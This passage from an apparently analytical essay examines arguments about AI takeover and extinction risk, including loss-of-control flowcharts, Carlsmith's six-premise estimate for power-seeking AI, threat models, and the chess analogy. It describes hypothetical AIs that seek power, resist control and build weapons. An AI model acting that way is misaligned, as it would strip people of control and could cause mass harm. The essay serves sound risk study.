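In the sudden loss-of-control example, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin observes that people who argue for this danger usually leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. In the gradual example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive.

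The two flowcharts show that sudden and gradual losses of control need different safeguards, which a bare probability of extinction wouldn't reveal. Most of the useful safeguards against a sudden loss come early, such as halting development when a model gets too good at AI research. A gradual loss starts with general abilities that people want AI to have, so safeguards have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

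Chin acknowledges most of the method's limits. Each flowchart shows only one scenario and gives no probabilities. The extinction example comes from a work of fiction, so drawing it as a flowchart adds no evidence that it would happen.

Chin also compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and gradual loss to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares in under half an hour. Both show how quickly people can lose control of a system that seemed stable. But share prices rebounded within the same half-hour, and the Chilean dictatorship ended after 17 years, so neither case helps explain why a loss of control to AI would be permanent.

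### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

More detailed paths would do little to settle the debate if people disagreed mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often feature AI researchers. They had two language models separately turn each guest's remarks on AI risk into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third combine the results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

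Koçak and colleagues then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions were incompatible. To find out why, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. Facts were the subject of 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements.

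Yann LeCun gives one of the lowest estimates of the danger and Roman Yampolskiy one of the highest, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a failure. A path to catastrophe is well specified only if it includes answers to both questions.

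The study doesn't assess whether the premises are true, and it covers only guests on one podcast. The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but their check covered how the models extracted the arguments, not how the models compared them.

Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. A longer argument isn't necessarily weaker, because an extra premise makes the conclusion less likely if it is a further condition, but more likely if it is another reason for the same conclusion. LeCun's argument, for example, has three parallel routes to its conclusion, while Yampolskiy's is a single argument whose parts all work together.

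### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Suppose a path has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35.

The usual argument against detailed stories is that even if every step is very likely, the path as a whole probably won't happen. This argument applies only to steps that the path needs. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, but a 7–3 vote would have had the same effect. The exact story is therefore far less likely than something similar with the same ending.

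Now suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with only a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

Even if each of these routes is unlikely, the combined risk could still be 40%. Closing one route completely would then reduce the total only to 37%.

Routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, though. Most takeover stories need an AI whose goals lead it to resist control, and most ways of killing everyone need machines that can run without human workers. Suppose all ten routes share a step that has a 50% chance of happening, and each route then has a 10% chance. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

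0.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 0.33.

If the shared step has only a 10% chance of happening, and each of the ten routes then has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10%. Preventing the shared step would block all ten routes. Knowing which steps the routes share is therefore more useful than knowing the details of any one route.

Sienicki and Sienicki apply similar reasoning to safeguards. They follow each path from an initial failure, identify the barriers that should stop it, and ask why those barriers might fail. They warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same institutions or communications.

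They also reject multiplying an AI's capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single risk score. If any factor were zero, the score would be zero, yet a system with no autonomy could still help somebody build a weapon. A single action can also do lasting harm, even if the AI never acts again.

Even a correct probability can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 15 of those 20. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe is 75%. A new safeguard prevents 12 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the others, leaving three of each kind. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls to 50%, but the world is safer because permanent losses now occur in three futures instead of five.

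Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own. They suggest measuring smaller quantities first, such as how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time and how often they can then stop it. The Hugging Face break-in is one discouraging data point on detection. But results from today's systems might not apply to more capable ones, and no number of small recoveries would show that civilisation could recover from a global disaster.

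### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a whole argument. The argument does not rely on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a single dominant system or an AI that maximises a utility function. Carlsmith gives each of its six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
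|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
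| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes would be enough for that. If both of the 40% figures became 56%, for example, the product would be 10%. Raising all six figures by ten points, with the last one stopping at 100%, gives 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%. People who differ only slightly on every premise can therefore end up nearly eight times apart.

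The first two figures now look low, since companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both premises were certain, the other four would still give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or almost 10%. This assumes that the later figures stay the same. If capable systems arrive much sooner than Carlsmith expected, there will be less time to learn how to control them, which could make the later premises more likely too.

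Multiplying can produce too small a number if the later figures don't take full account of the earlier ones, as Harms argued about a similar calculation. Carlsmith states his conditions explicitly and includes an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. *Threat Model Literature Review* also notes that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and that Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence even if every AI does what its users want, so this path would not need the third premise.

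Carlsmith is precise about which claims his conclusion needs, but he doesn't specify a weapon, a company or a sequence of events. This keeps the number of steps small, but the fifth premise then has to cover everything from the first trillion dollars of damage to the permanent defeat of humanity. The 40% probability he gives it is a judgement about many routes at once. The detailed stories and RAND's work on extinction are attempts to find out what that step would involve.

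### Defending against an unspecified threat

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. He considers risk models important for finding solutions, and thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind. Which solutions are useful depends on the route to catastrophe. Better security against model theft, for instance, could stop Sable but would do little against Agent-5, which gets most of its power from people who choose to rely on it.

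Specific accounts are also easier to correct. The gradual accounts describe how people would lose their influence, so Jedlička could object that they leave out public resistance. Nobody could make such a specific objection to the claim that AI will somehow win.

The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that people struggled to imagine viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

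The history of disease also shows that people can defend themselves against something they don't understand. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from plague areas wait for a month before entering, about five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it. The officials didn't need to know how plague spread to see that keeping travellers apart might help, but they had already seen it kill many people. No one has seen a superintelligence, so the case for costly precautions against one relies more on argument.

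Some defence is therefore possible even against a threat whose route nobody has specified. Companies can limit what their AI systems have access to and keep the ability to shut them down, and governments can ban the most capable systems. But these general defences can be expensive, and without a route it is hard to decide how much to spend on each. A government with a fixed budget can't choose sensibly between air filters and limits on robot factories unless it has some idea how an attack would succeed.

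People can still partly assess the danger without knowing what route an AI would take. They can ask whether the AI is more capable than its opponents, whether its goals conflict with theirs, and whether it can get the resources it needs. If all three are true, the lack of a detailed plan is little reassurance. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a chess program when they defend the Sable story.

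### Where the chess comparison holds

Chess ratings put a number on how predictable the result is. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, not openings or tactics. A spectator would have to play as well as the program to predict its moves, so being unable to predict them is no reason to expect the human to win.

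But chess ratings come from past games, and there is no such record of AI takeovers. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that if an AI is far better than humans at winning this kind of conflict, people shouldn't expect to foresee its methods. It assumes that some AI will be that much better, and gives no evidence for it.

Some games also leave no room for greater skill. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The real world is much more complicated, so a superintelligence would surely find possibilities that people had missed, but it would still face physical limits, such as how long a factory takes to build or how far a disease can spread among isolated communities. Working out how much these limits would constrain it requires detailed study, which the chess comparison seems to make unnecessary.

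A large enough advantage in resources can beat greater skill too. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match five to one against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs, which started every game without one of its knights. Humanity would start with a much bigger advantage than a knight. The comparison with chess also leaves out that people can choose not to build the AI, or can switch it off while they still can.

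Rendall and colleagues use a comparison without fixed rules, likening people who expect to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, or gorillas trying to control humans. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of the AI systems they build.

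Chess also has only one way to lose, whereas people might or might not survive an AI's victory. Foreseeing the winner doesn't settle that.

The comparison becomes more convincing as an AI gains resources. In *AI 2027*, it fits the robot armies of 2029 much better than Agent-5 in late 2027. A specified route is therefore most needed for the period in between, when the AI starts out materially weaker than humans and has to become stronger without being stopped.
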